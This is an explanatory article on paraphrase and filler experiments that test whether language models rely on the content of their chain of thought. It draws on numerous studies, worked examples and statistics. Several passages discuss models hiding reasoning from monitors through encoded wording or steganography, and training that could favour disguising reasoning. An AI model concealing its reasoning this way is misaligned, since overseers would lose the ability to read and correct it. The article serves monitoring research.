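# Paraphrase and Filler Controls for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

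## What the two controls are meant to separate

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a large language model writes before its final answer. Models tend to solve more multi-step problems when they write one. Many researchers also hope to use the text for oversight, by having a person or another program read it to check how the model arrived at its answer. Whether that can work depends on why the text helps, and the paraphrase control and the filler control are two experiments on that question. In a paraphrase control, the experimenter rewords the chain, keeps its meaning, and has the model answer from the new wording. In a filler control, the experimenter replaces the chain with text that carries no information about the problem, such as a row of dots. In both, the experimenter measures how often the model still gets the answer right.

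Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write chains of thought by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. They listed several advantages of the method, including that intermediate steps let a model spend more computation on harder problems and that the steps suggest how the model might have reached its answer. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, which is why researchers run controls.

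### How a model uses text it has already written

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It makes one forward pass to produce each new token. In that pass, the text so far goes through a fixed stack of layers as lists of numbers, one list per token. The model then uses the output at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and starts another pass.

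Nearly all leading models are Transformers. Most or all layers of a Transformer contain an attention step, in which each position takes in information from the internal states of earlier positions. These states are the numbers the network has computed at those positions, and they can hold much more than the identity of a word. They don't change as the text grows, so the software stores the parts that attention needs in the key-value (KV) cache and reuses them on every later pass. Every token, whether a dot or a number, therefore leaves a column of stored states that later positions can use.

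Within the network, information can only move upward through the layers and forward along the text. A result computed at layer 40 is available to later positions only from layer 41 on. To get it back to layer 1, the model has to write it down. Once the model outputs the token "84", that token enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can use it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a Transformer has to go through the written chain at some point. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make the argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* by treating the network as a circuit. Between two written tokens, a Transformer can do a vast amount of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence. That limit grows in proportion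 to the number of layers and only logarithmically with the length of the text.

A chain gives a model intermediate results in readable form, which later passes can start from, and many extra positions at which to compute. A row of dots supplies only the extra positions. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain how these could still help. The internal states above the dots can hold work on the question, and the position that produces the answer can draw on them, even though the dots look the same whatever the question was. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, traced a relay of this kind in the attention patterns of an open-weight model, from the question to the filler and from the filler to the answer. A dot can't carry a result back down to the first layer, however, because it is the same dot regardless of what the network computed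 above it.

This account assumes that a model runs a fixed, modest number of layers per written token, which is less true of some newer designs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses architectures that pass internal states from one step to the next alongside or instead of words, which could allow a far longer series of unwritten steps. In September 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) and *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model has a new architecture that uses "recurrent depth", which means running the internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Sheffield and colleagues quote a response from OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra,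 is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, the account above still applies to Astra, but the limit on unwritten reasoning is somewhat higher.

### Faithfulness and reliance

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran both controls in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They take their definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), under which an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast of reoffending together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst case there. They reject human judgements of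 an explanation's quality as evidence of faithfulness because such judgements measure plausibility. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation leaves out part of the process it describes.

Reliance is the degree to which the answer changes when the chain changes. An experimenter can measure it by editing the chain and comparing answers. Measuring faithfulness directly would require independent knowledge of what happened inside the model, and Lanham and colleagues name the lack of such knowledge as a key limitation of their work.

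A model's answer can depend on its chain of thought even if the chain doesn't accurately describe how the model reached that answer, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the placement of the commas in a chain determines the final answer, while the words set out a plausible derivation that plays no part. The answer depends entirely on the chain, and changes if the chain is removed, but the derivation doesn't describe how the model got there. Now suppose a model multiplies, subtracts and divides within a single forward pass, and then writes down exactly those operations. The text describes the process correctly but has no effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues allow for both cases. Post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning written after the answer was already settled, can still be faithful, and reasoning that isn't post-hoc can still be unfaithful, though they think it has fewer ways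 to be.

Papers do not always keep the two words apart. *CASE* (2026), which presents a method for making chains more faithful, includes a filler test among its faithfulness metrics. The test replaces every token of the chain with an ellipsis and counts how often the answer changes:

FT = (1/M) × (number of questions whose answer changes),

where M is the number of questions, 500 in this case. The description of the metric is accurate: a higher score indicates stronger reliance on the chain. But the chain with the coded commas would get a perfect score, and it would do so under the heading of faithfulness.

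Agreement between chain and answer is even weaker evidence. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) has models produce an intermediate structure, applies a fixed rule to it to get a decision, and checks whether the model's own decision matches. The two could match even if the model reached its decision directly from the question, without using the structure. To find out whether the model relies on the structure, the experimenter has to change it and see whether the decision changes accordingly.

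### Four explanations, and one problem in three versions

Take a small problem. A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each, sells 36 of the rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does the baker fill? (The answer is 12.)

| Version | Text between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Original chain | 6 × 14 = 84 rolls. After selling 36, the baker has 84 − 36 = 48. These go into bags of 4. |
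| Paraphrased chain | Six trays holding 14 rolls apiece come to 84. Take away the 36 sold and 48 remain, to be packed four to a bag. |
| Dots | . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . |

The chain omits the last step because, if it ended with "so 12 bags", the model could copy the 12 from either the original or the paraphrase, and the comparison would show little about the rest of the text.

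Suppose the model gets problems like this right more often with the original chain than without it. The obvious explanation is that the model uses the chain's content, much as a person would. If so, later passes start from the 84 and then the 48 written in the chain, and the model only has to divide 48 by 4 at the end.

The wording itself might help instead. This is called encoded reasoning, in which the chain carries information in a form a human reader wouldn't recognise, such as its punctuation or its choice between synonyms. In the baker's chain, writing "has" instead of "is left with" might, in principle, tip later passes toward one answer. Lanham and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could produce such a code. Training might reward correct answers while implicitly penalising length, which favours packing more into fewer words, or it might penalise some kinds of reasoning,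 which favours disguising them. Korbak and colleagues point out that even when a model has to pass information through its chain, people won't necessarily be able to understand that information. But they expect current models to use words more or less as people do, because the models learned from human text.

Another possibility is that the extra tokens help by giving the model more room to compute, and it hardly matters which tokens they are. The model would compute 84 and 48 in its internal states, and the visible arithmetic would play no part in reaching the answer. Pfau and colleagues call the filler setting a limit case of unfaithfulness, since dots can't describe any reasoning. Tests of this possibility go back at least to Wei and colleagues, who had models write as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem.

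Finally, the model may have computed its answer before it wrote anything. A strong model can do the baker's sum in one pass. The chain is then post-hoc and shouldn't raise accuracy, because the model would have given the same answer without it. This explanation covers cases where a chain doesn't help, and it is why experiments should always measure the no-chain baseline, the model's accuracy when it must answer immediately, without a chain or filler.

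These explanations can be true together. A model might read 84 from the text it has written and do the subtraction internally while it writes the next few words. The list is also incomplete, as Lanham and colleagues say of their own hypotheses. In a footnote, they mention that careful-sounding prose might prompt a model to imitate a careful writer and so answer better, whatever the prose says. Wei and colleagues considered whether a chain might just help the model access relevant knowledge, and tested this by having the model write its chain after the answer. Paraphrase and filler controls are poorly suited to detect either effect. A good paraphrase would probably preserve the careful tone and the relevant vocabulary, and dots would remove both, so the results would look the same as if the model were relying on the chain's content.

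### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the accuracy to expect if one explanation were the whole story. "Baseline" is the no-chain baseline.

| Explanation | Original chain | Paraphrased chain | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content does the work | Above baseline | About equal to the original | At baseline |
| The wording carries encoded reasoning | Above baseline | Below the original; at baseline if the rewording destroys the whole code | At baseline |
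| The extra tokens do the work | Above baseline | About equal to the original, if the length is similar | About equal to the original |
| The answer came before the chain | At baseline | At baseline | At baseline |

Only the paraphrase column separates content from encoded wording, and only the dots column separates content from extra tokens. The post *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* describes both an answer that changes under paraphrase and an answer that stays the same under dots as signs of unfaithful reasoning. But an answer can stay the same under dots either because the model settled on it before the chain or because it used the extra tokens for computation. Checking whether the dots beat the baseline distinguishes these cases. The bottom row is also ambiguous, because a chain can change many answers, half for the better and half for the worse,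 and leave accuracy the same. It's therefore worth comparing the individual answers too.

Each control can rule out one kind of failure, but only under certain conditions. Lanham and colleagues similarly present their tests as layers of defence, none conclusive alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), where steganography means hiding a message in innocent-looking text, examines a test that trains one model on original reasoning and another on paraphrases. If the two models do equally well, the original reasoning may have contained no code, or it may have contained one that survived the rewording. A simple paraphrase control has the same limitation. In the baker's chain, a sentence-by-sentence paraphrase would preserve a code in the order of the steps.

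Filler results are also ambiguous. If dots bring no gain, they aren't enough for that model on that task, but the model may still do unwritten computation while processing real words. If dots do bring a gain, extra computation is only one possible explanation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) note that filler may also act as a cue about how to proceed, and that inserting it shifts positions and attention patterns. They decline to attribute the gain to computation alone.

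If rewording the chain does no harm and replacing it with dots gives no benefit, that is good evidence that the model uses the chain's content. But the chain may still leave out something that affected the answer. The model might have used the 84 and the 48 and also relied on a hint elsewhere in the prompt that is missing from the chain, and neither control would detect that. Korbak and colleagues raise the same worry about hard tasks, where a model has to write down some of its reasoning, because the written part may look benign while the incriminating part stays hidden.

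## Designing the comparison

In both paraphrase and filler experiments, the model answers each question several times, with different text between the question and the answer each time. Everything else should stay the same. Even then, the result means little if the original chain of thought didn't help the model, or if the edited version still contains the answer.

### The conditions

A basic experiment has four conditions: no chain, the full chain, the edited chain (a paraphrase or filler), and a sham edit. The sham edit disturbs the format as the real edit does but leaves the wording intact.

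The sham edit checks whether a model reacts to an edit just because it is odd. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that when an experimenter inserts sentences the model didn't write into its chain, they often read as out of place, and the model ignores them or soon writes something that overrides them. In one example, the inserted sentence was "But I'm not sure", and the model continued its task as if the sentence weren't there.

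In a paraphrase experiment, a sham edit sends the chain through the same processing as the real edit without rewording it. If the experimenter cuts the chain into blocks to paraphrase them, the sham uses the same blocks, since cutting alone may lower accuracy. For filler dots, one option is to put the dots after the intact chain. The drop in accuracy from the full chain to the sham then estimates the harm done by the format, and the drop from the sham to the real edit estimates the effect of changing the text.

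Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, used a very light sham edit. Their models worked in a small simulated file system where some files were locked. To test how much the models' answers depended on the lock status given in their reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi swapped "locked" and "unlocked" in that reasoning. The sham edit put the same words in capitals, which changes the tokens but not the meaning. They then asked the model about the file and took the log-probability of "locked" minus that of "unlocked". For files that were locked, Qwen3-8B scored 8.8 with its original reasoning, 8.3 with the capitals and 2.5 with the opposite word. Almost all of the fall therefore came from the change in meaning.

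### Getting an answer out of the model

If the model can write freely after an edited chain, it may redo the missing reasoning and undo the effect of the edit. Many experimenters therefore force it to answer immediately. Lanham and colleagues followed the chain with a request for the single most likely answer, wrote the opening words of the model's reply themselves, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. *Thought Anchors* (2025) similarly interrupts long chains after a given sentence, appends "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of a box for the result, and repeats this 100 times to get a distribution of answers.

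The forcing text has to be the same in every condition. The no-chain baseline is the easiest to get wrong, because even one sentence written before the answer is a short chain. In models with a built-in reasoning mode, Mouseli and Moayedi could switch reasoning on and off without changing the weights, but they point out that this still compares two interfaces, one with a reasoning block and one without.

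A tighter comparison used 400 saved prompts per model, each completed with several reasoning blocks. One was empty, one held the model's own reasoning, one held as many dots as that reasoning had tokens, and one held reasoning from a different episode. Because every version starts from the same saved prompt, the models can't drift into different situations before the comparison begins.

### The chain has to help

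If a chain doesn't raise accuracy, there is no gain to attribute to its content, wording or extra tokens. The eight multiple-choice tasks in Lanham and colleagues show how often this is a problem. They used a 175-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to act as an assistant. For each question, they sampled 100 chains with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.8, and nucleus sampling at 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens). The chains were short by today's standards, averaging four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.

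| Task | Kind of question | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28 | 43 | +15.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59 | 63 | +4.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68 | 71 | +3.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82 | 84 | +2.7 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Harder grade-school science | 88 | 90 | +2.3 |
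| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 42 | 43 | +1.0 |
| ARC (Easy) | Easier grade-school science | 96 | 96 | +0.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |

Only on AQuA could altering the chain lower accuracy by much. On ARC (Easy), a paraphrase that destroyed everything useful in the chain would lower accuracy by less than a point, and a reader could easily mistake that small drop for proof that wording doesn't matter.

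The retained share makes the problem visible. It is the part of the chain's accuracy gain that survives an edit:

retained share = (A_edited − A_none) / (A_full − A_none),

where A_edited, A_none and A_full are the accuracies with the edited chain, with no chain and with the full chain. A share of 1 means that the edit kept the whole gain, and 0 means that it kept none. On AQuA, losing one point of accuracy lowers the share by about 0.07. On LogiQA it lowers the share by about 1, from everything to nothing. On HellaSwag the formula breaks down because the denominator is negative. If an edited chain there scored 64%, even worse than the full chain, its retained share would be 1.4. The share is therefore worth reporting only where the chain clearly helps, and always with the three accuracies behind it.

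Newer models on harder questions meet this requirement easily. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write a chain and the same or another model answer from it, using the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. In one of their eight pairings, the chain raised accuracy from 12.0% to 70.7% on MATH-Hard (competition mathematics), from 49.8% to 79.7% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and from 74.1% to 87.7% on MedQA (medical exam questions). They also report a ratio that looks like the retained share. However, its zero is a chain with all its words shuffled and its one is a chain with only its sentences shuffled, so a "recovery of 0.9" isn't a retained share of 0.9.

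### Accuracy or changed answers

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes two ways to score an answer. The experimenter can check whether it is correct or whether it matches the answer the model gave after its original chain. Accuracy is the right score for explaining why chains help, but counting changed answers is better for finding out what drives the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Even when a paper calls this second score faithfulness, it measures the model's reliance on the chain.

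The two scores can disagree. On LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only one point. But when Lanham and colleagues cut chains short at different points, the answer changed more often on LogiQA than on any other task except AQuA.

A third option is to score probabilities. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) forces an answer after each of the T tokens of a chain and averages how far the probability of the final answer then stands from its value after the full chain:

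CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

Here p_k is the probability after the first k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are equal. The same kind of score works for paraphrases. It can detect effects that leave the answer unchanged, which is both a strength and a weakness. When Mouseli and Moayedi swapped the lock words in Qwen3-8B's reasoning about locked files, the log-probability of moving the file rose by 4.2, which means the probability rose by a factor of more than 60. But across all the edited reasoning from both of their models, the swap changed the decision about moving the file in only one case.

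Changed-answer scores also need a baseline, because answers can change even without an edit. Mouseli and Moayedi reran unchanged prompts with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The models gave the same command in 147 to 149 of 150 cases when they answered directly, but in only 96 to 117 when they reasoned first, because small numerical differences between runs can make a long text diverge. A 30% change rate after editing those prompts and letting the models reason afresh would therefore not show that the edits had an effect. Lanham and colleagues dealt with this by plotting how often two independently sampled chains lead to the same answer.

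*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) applies the same logic to test whether models can report interventions on their own internal states. In some runs, the model gets all the questions but no intervention, and its false alarm rate in those runs is the baseline for the others. In a paraphrase experiment, reruns and sham edits give the corresponding baseline rate of changed answers.

It is tempting to score only the questions that the model got right with its original chain. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show what this does. They gave models arithmetic problems built from linked steps, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the model arrived at the new correct answer. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did so on 50.7% of 1,000 problems. Among the problems whose original version it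 had solved, the figure was 58.1%. The gap follows from an identity:

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where A is 1 if the model responds correctly to the change and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if it solved the original problem. The gap is positive whenever the two tend to go together, for instance because some problems are easier than others. Differences in the number of operations accounted for about 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. Three other models had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, two of them too small to distinguish from zero. Scoring every question avoids the problem.

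Scores should count every question, including those with no usable answer. If a strange-looking edit makes the model produce more blanks and the experimenter drops them, the edited condition is scored on an easier set of questions. The denominator also changed in Mouseli and Moayedi's results. When they gave Qwen3-8B a correct table of which files were locked, the share of its attempted moves that broke the rules fell from 49% to 32%, but the number of violations rose from 21 to 32 because the model attempted far more moves.

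### Keeping the answer out of the edited chain

The baker's chain stopped before the answer so that the model couldn't copy it, but chains that models write themselves usually include it. Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps, so they didn't test paraphrases of whole chains. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how badly an answer statement can distort a result.

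Garcia examined corruption studies, in which an experimenter puts errors into one part of a chain and takes the drop in accuracy as a sign of how much that part matters. The main dataset was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose worked solutions end with "The answer is" and a number. Garcia altered the arithmetic in the first, middle or last third of each solution, then repeated this with the answer statement removed or replaced by a sentence with no information. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model that solved only 6% of the problems from the question alone.

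| Chain | Intact (%) | First third corrupted (%) | Middle third corrupted (%) | Last third corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer statement | 97 | 98 | 97 | 21 |
| Without it | 96 | 94 | 90 | 92 |

Without the answer statement, corrupting the last third causes a drop of 4 points instead of 76, and the middle third becomes the most important. The top row alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the model relies only on the last steps. The same thing happened with competition mathematics and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the drop from corrupting the last third shrank from 63 points to 3.

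Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer statement separately. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 95% with wrong reasoning and a correct answer statement, and 40% with correct reasoning and a wrong answer statement. The newer Qwen3-8B scored 99% and 35% in the same two conditions. This is a problem for a careless paraphrase control, because a paraphraser could garble every step of the reasoning and accuracy would hardly move as long as it copied the last line correctly.

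Several further tests narrow down the cause. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the chain to a heading before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 2% of cases instead of 59%. Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong answer about as often after chains it had written itself (69%) as after ready-made ones (63%). A version of Qwen 2.5-7B without instruction training followed it more often than the version with it (90% against 59%), so instruction training can't be the main cause. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through writing its own chains, it gave the right answer 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 56% after the whole chain. The model evidently needed the steps while writing, but it copies the answer when it reads a finished chain that states one.

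Larger models are less prone to this, though how much less depends on the comparison. The next table shows the results when the reasoning was correct but the answer statement was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy with a correct statement (%) | Accuracy with a wrong statement (%) | Gave the wrong statement's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97 | 28 | 63 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 2 | 98 |
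| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96 | 94 | 1 |

The drop from 100% at 7 billion parameters to 1% at 32 billion overstates the trend, because the 7B model was given a more forceful version of the wrong statement. When all sizes were given the same version, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases at 7B, 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B. That is still a steep decline, but Qwen3-14B, which was given the forceful version, followed it almost half the time. The answer statement also distorts corruption results at sizes where models rarely follow a wrong answer. For Qwen 2.5-14B, corrupting the last third caused a 17-point drop with the answer statement and a 2-point drop without it. Garcia tested nothing above 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is unknown, but guarding against it takes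 little effort.

Wang and Wei's results are compatible with Garcia's, though they seem to conflict at first. When Wang and Wei deleted every sentence that declared an answer, about 3% to 11% of the words, accuracy didn't detectably change on MMLU-Pro or MedQA and changed by about half a point on LogiQA. Garcia's small model also did nearly as well without the answer statement (96%) as with it (97%). The model can often work without an answer statement, but when there is one, it may hide the damage an edit has done to the rest of the reasoning.

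Garcia proposes three checks for corruption studies:

1. Show with a paired test that the model does better with the chain than with the question alone.
2. Record where in the chain the answer appears.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three.

For benchmarks whose chains end with the answer, Garcia adds a second run without the answer statement. The first two checks apply directly to paraphrase and filler controls. The third matters when an experimenter edits only part of a chain.

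Removing the answer statement can itself distort measured accuracy. In one version, Garcia replaced the statement with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of its answer in 94 of 100 cases, and its measured accuracy fell to 6%. In another run, with the steps but no answer statement, the same model scored 32% under strict marking and 99% when Garcia ignored the minus signs. Three more neutral replacements, tested on 500 problems, gave accuracies of 61%, 70% and 75%. It is safer to delete the statement outright or try several replacements, and to read a sample of the answers before trusting the marking.

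Deleting the last sentence may not be enough, either. In the baker's problem, a chain without "so 12 bags" could still contain "48 ÷ 4 = 12". *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) looks for the first point at which a chain reveals the correct answer. For AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, it searches the text for the correct number standing alone. This search can produce a false match if the number appears earlier in some other role. For tasks where the answer can take many forms, it has another language model find the first complete statement of the answer. The natural next step is to cut the chain at the point found and use the shortened version as the full chain, so that the original and the paraphrase both stop short of the answer.

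### Comparing the same questions: an invented example

Suppose a model answers 500 questions under each condition, with the chains cut before they reveal the answer. These numbers are invented.

| Condition | Correct answers | Accuracy | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 200 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Filler | 230 | 0.46 | 0.125 |
| Paraphrased chain | 425 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Full chain | 440 | 0.88 | 1 |

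The chain gains 48 points, from 0.40 to 0.88. Filler retains (0.46 − 0.40) / 0.48 = 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125 of that gain, and the paraphrase retains (0.85 − 0.40) / 0.48 = 0.45 / 0.48, or about 0.94.

Is the 3-point loss under paraphrase real, or could it be chance? One way to find out is to treat the two conditions as separate samples of 500 questions. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 500 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 500) ≈ 0.022.

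The result is inconclusive on this analysis because the loss is only 1.4 standard errors. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the paraphrase had no effect, is about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 7.

But the questions are the same in both conditions, and that analysis throws the information away. Much of the uncertainty in it comes from the fact that some questions are harder than others, which affects both conditions alike. A paired analysis looks at what happened to each question:

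| | Paraphrase correct | Paraphrase wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain correct | 415 | 25 |
| Full chain wrong | 10 | 50 |

The exact form of McNemar's test, also called a sign test, leaves out the 465 questions with the same outcome in both conditions, since they are not evidence for either one. Of the other 35, 25 went from right to wrong under paraphrase and 10 went from wrong to right. If rewording made no difference, each of the 35 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would have a probability of about 0.017. The loss is therefore significant at the usual 0.05 level, and its 95% interval is now about 0.7 to 5.3 points. Garcia used the exact test on the 4-point loss described above, where 18 answers got worse and 6 got better out of 300 (p ≈ 0.02), and Wang and Wei used McNemar's test on 1,500 examples per condition.

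How much pairing helps depends on how closely the answers agree across conditions. Filler produced a net gain of 30 correct answers over the no-chain baseline. If 60 answers changed from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, the p-value is about 0.002. If 140 changed from wrong to right and 110 from right to wrong, it is about 0.07. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a paper should also report how many answers changed in each direction.

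A statistically significant loss isn't necessarily large, and it doesn't show that the original wording held a hidden code. If a sham edit scored 0.86, two of the three lost points would come from the disturbed format, leaving one for the wording and any mistakes the paraphraser made. It would also be wrong to keep only the 440 questions that the model got right with the full chain. On those questions, the paraphrase loses 25 answers, or 5.7%, and the 10 it gained elsewhere are left out. Even a plain rerun of the original condition would show some loss on that subset, because those answers can only change for the worse.

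When an experimenter samples many chains per question, as Lanham and colleagues did, the chains for the same question are not independent evidence. A hundred chains for each of 50 questions are much less informative than one chain for each of 5,000. The usual remedy is a bootstrap, in which the experimenter draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each question together, and recalculates the result, repeating this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Mouseli and Moayedi resampled whole episodes because commands within an episode depend on one another. The same procedure gives a confidence interval for the retained share, provided that each round recalculates all three accuracies, because the chain's gain in the denominator is also uncertain.

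## Rewording the chain when the model answers

### The 2023 procedure

Because a paraphrase of a whole chain would usually repeat the answer, Lanham and colleagues reworded only the opening of each chain and let the model write the rest. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Split a chain that the model has already written into sentences. Take the first sentence, then the first two, then the first three, and so on.
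2. Give each of these openings to a language model, without the question, and ask for a rewrite "conveying exactly the same information but using different wording".
3. Put the reworded opening into the original prompt and let the model continue the chain to its end.
4. Ask for the single most likely answer, and compare the accuracy with that of the untouched chains.

The paraphraser doesn't see the question because it could solve the problem and might then write text that leads to the right answer whatever the original said. The tested model continues the chain so that it has to work from the reworded text instead of copying a result. In the baker's problem, the paraphraser might turn "6 × 14 = 84 rolls" into "Six trays holding 14 rolls apiece come to 84", and the tested model would still have to subtract and divide.

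Accuracy closely matched the original on almost all of the eight tasks, however much of the chain Lanham and colleagues reworded. They also checked how often the reworded chain led to the same answer as the original. On most tasks, this agreement rose smoothly as they reworded more sentences, as one would expect if the content matters, since a longer opening settles more of the content. If the chains had contained a code, a paraphrase that stopped in the middle would have corrupted the message and the model would have had to rebuild it, so agreement would have stayed flat or fallen. Six-sentence chains on AQuA and LogiQA were a slight exception, with flatter curves at first. Lanham and colleagues don't rule out some encoding there, but point out that it can't have contributed much to accuracy.

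This is decent evidence about one model from 2023. Its chains were short, which left little room for a code, and they improved accuracy much only on AQuA, so a paraphrase had little gain to remove on the other tasks. Letting the model continue after the paraphrase also weakens the test, because the model writes the remaining sentences in its own words and could redo a calculation or start a new code.

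In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) tested whether further training on a narrow task makes a model's reasoning less faithful. They reversed the procedure by rewording the last steps of each chain and leaving the earlier ones unchanged, and they counted an unchanged answer as a sign of faithful reasoning. But the last steps usually contain the answer statement, so the answer may stay the same only because the paraphraser copied that statement correctly.

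### Choosing and checking a paraphraser

A paraphraser is itself a language model and can change more than the wording. The baker's chain shows three ways this can spoil the comparison.

| Fault | Original | Paraphrase | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a mistake | 6 × 14 = 74 rolls. After selling 36, the baker has 38. | Six trays of 14 make 84 rolls, and 48 remain once 36 are sold. | Accuracy rises, which can hide a loss caused by the new wording |
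| Drops a step | 84 − 36 = 48. These go into bags of 4. | The baker sells 36 of the 84 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. | Accuracy may fall, which looks like encoded reasoning |
| Reveals the answer | The baker has 48 rolls. These go into bags of 4. | The 48 rolls fill 12 bags of 4. | The model can copy the answer, whatever happened to the other steps |

Hiding the question makes the first and third faults less likely but doesn't prevent them. Without the question, a paraphraser can still detect that 6 × 14 isn't 74 and work out the 12 from the last example.

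Some experimenters hide the problem from the paraphraser, but von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave theirs both the problem and the reasoning, and addressed it as an expert mathematician. They told it to keep every piece of information and the order of the steps, and to stop before any final answer. If the paraphraser still helped solve the problem, that would have raised accuracy, so it can't explain the losses they found, but it could have made them look smaller.

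The choice of paraphraser also matters, because one from the same family as the tested model may share its wording patterns and could preserve a code unnoticed. Repeating the test with an unrelated paraphraser is an easy check. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and got similar scores. They also asked for paraphrases of about the same length as the original, which keeps the number of extra tokens roughly constant. If one service failed, their software tried the other, and if that failed too, it swapped in synonyms. Anyone using such a fallback should record when it is used, because a synonym swap is a much weaker edit.

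Heavier rewording is more likely to remove a code, but also more likely to change the meaning. Sheffield and colleagues suggest sometimes going beyond ordinary paraphrase. For example, if a chain contains a 20-digit number that doesn't clearly follow from anything else in the context, the paraphraser could replace it with a different random number, destroying any message hidden in the digits. But replacing the 84 in the baker's chain would ruin the reasoning, so the paraphraser has to distinguish numbers the reasoning depends on from unexplained ones.

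Numbers are the easiest part of a paraphrase to check. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes an automatic filter for paraphrased questions that would also work for chains. It accepts a paraphrase only if it contains the same numbers as the original, each the same number of times, and otherwise has a new one generated. The filter would wrongly reject the paraphrase of the baker's chain given at the start, which writes "six" and "four" as words and mentions the 84 only once. It would also wrongly accept a paraphrase that changed "84 − 36 = 48" to "84 − 48 = 36", which leads to 9 bags instead of 12.

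To check that the paraphrases kept their meaning, Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 of them with the originals by hand. They also had GPT-5.1 judge 100 from each of three subjects, and it found the reasoning logically equivalent in 98% of cases in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. Those are good rates, but they limit how small an effect of wording the experiment can detect. If 7% of the paraphrases changed the argument, a 3-point drop in accuracy is very weak evidence that wording matters, because the changed arguments could account for it.

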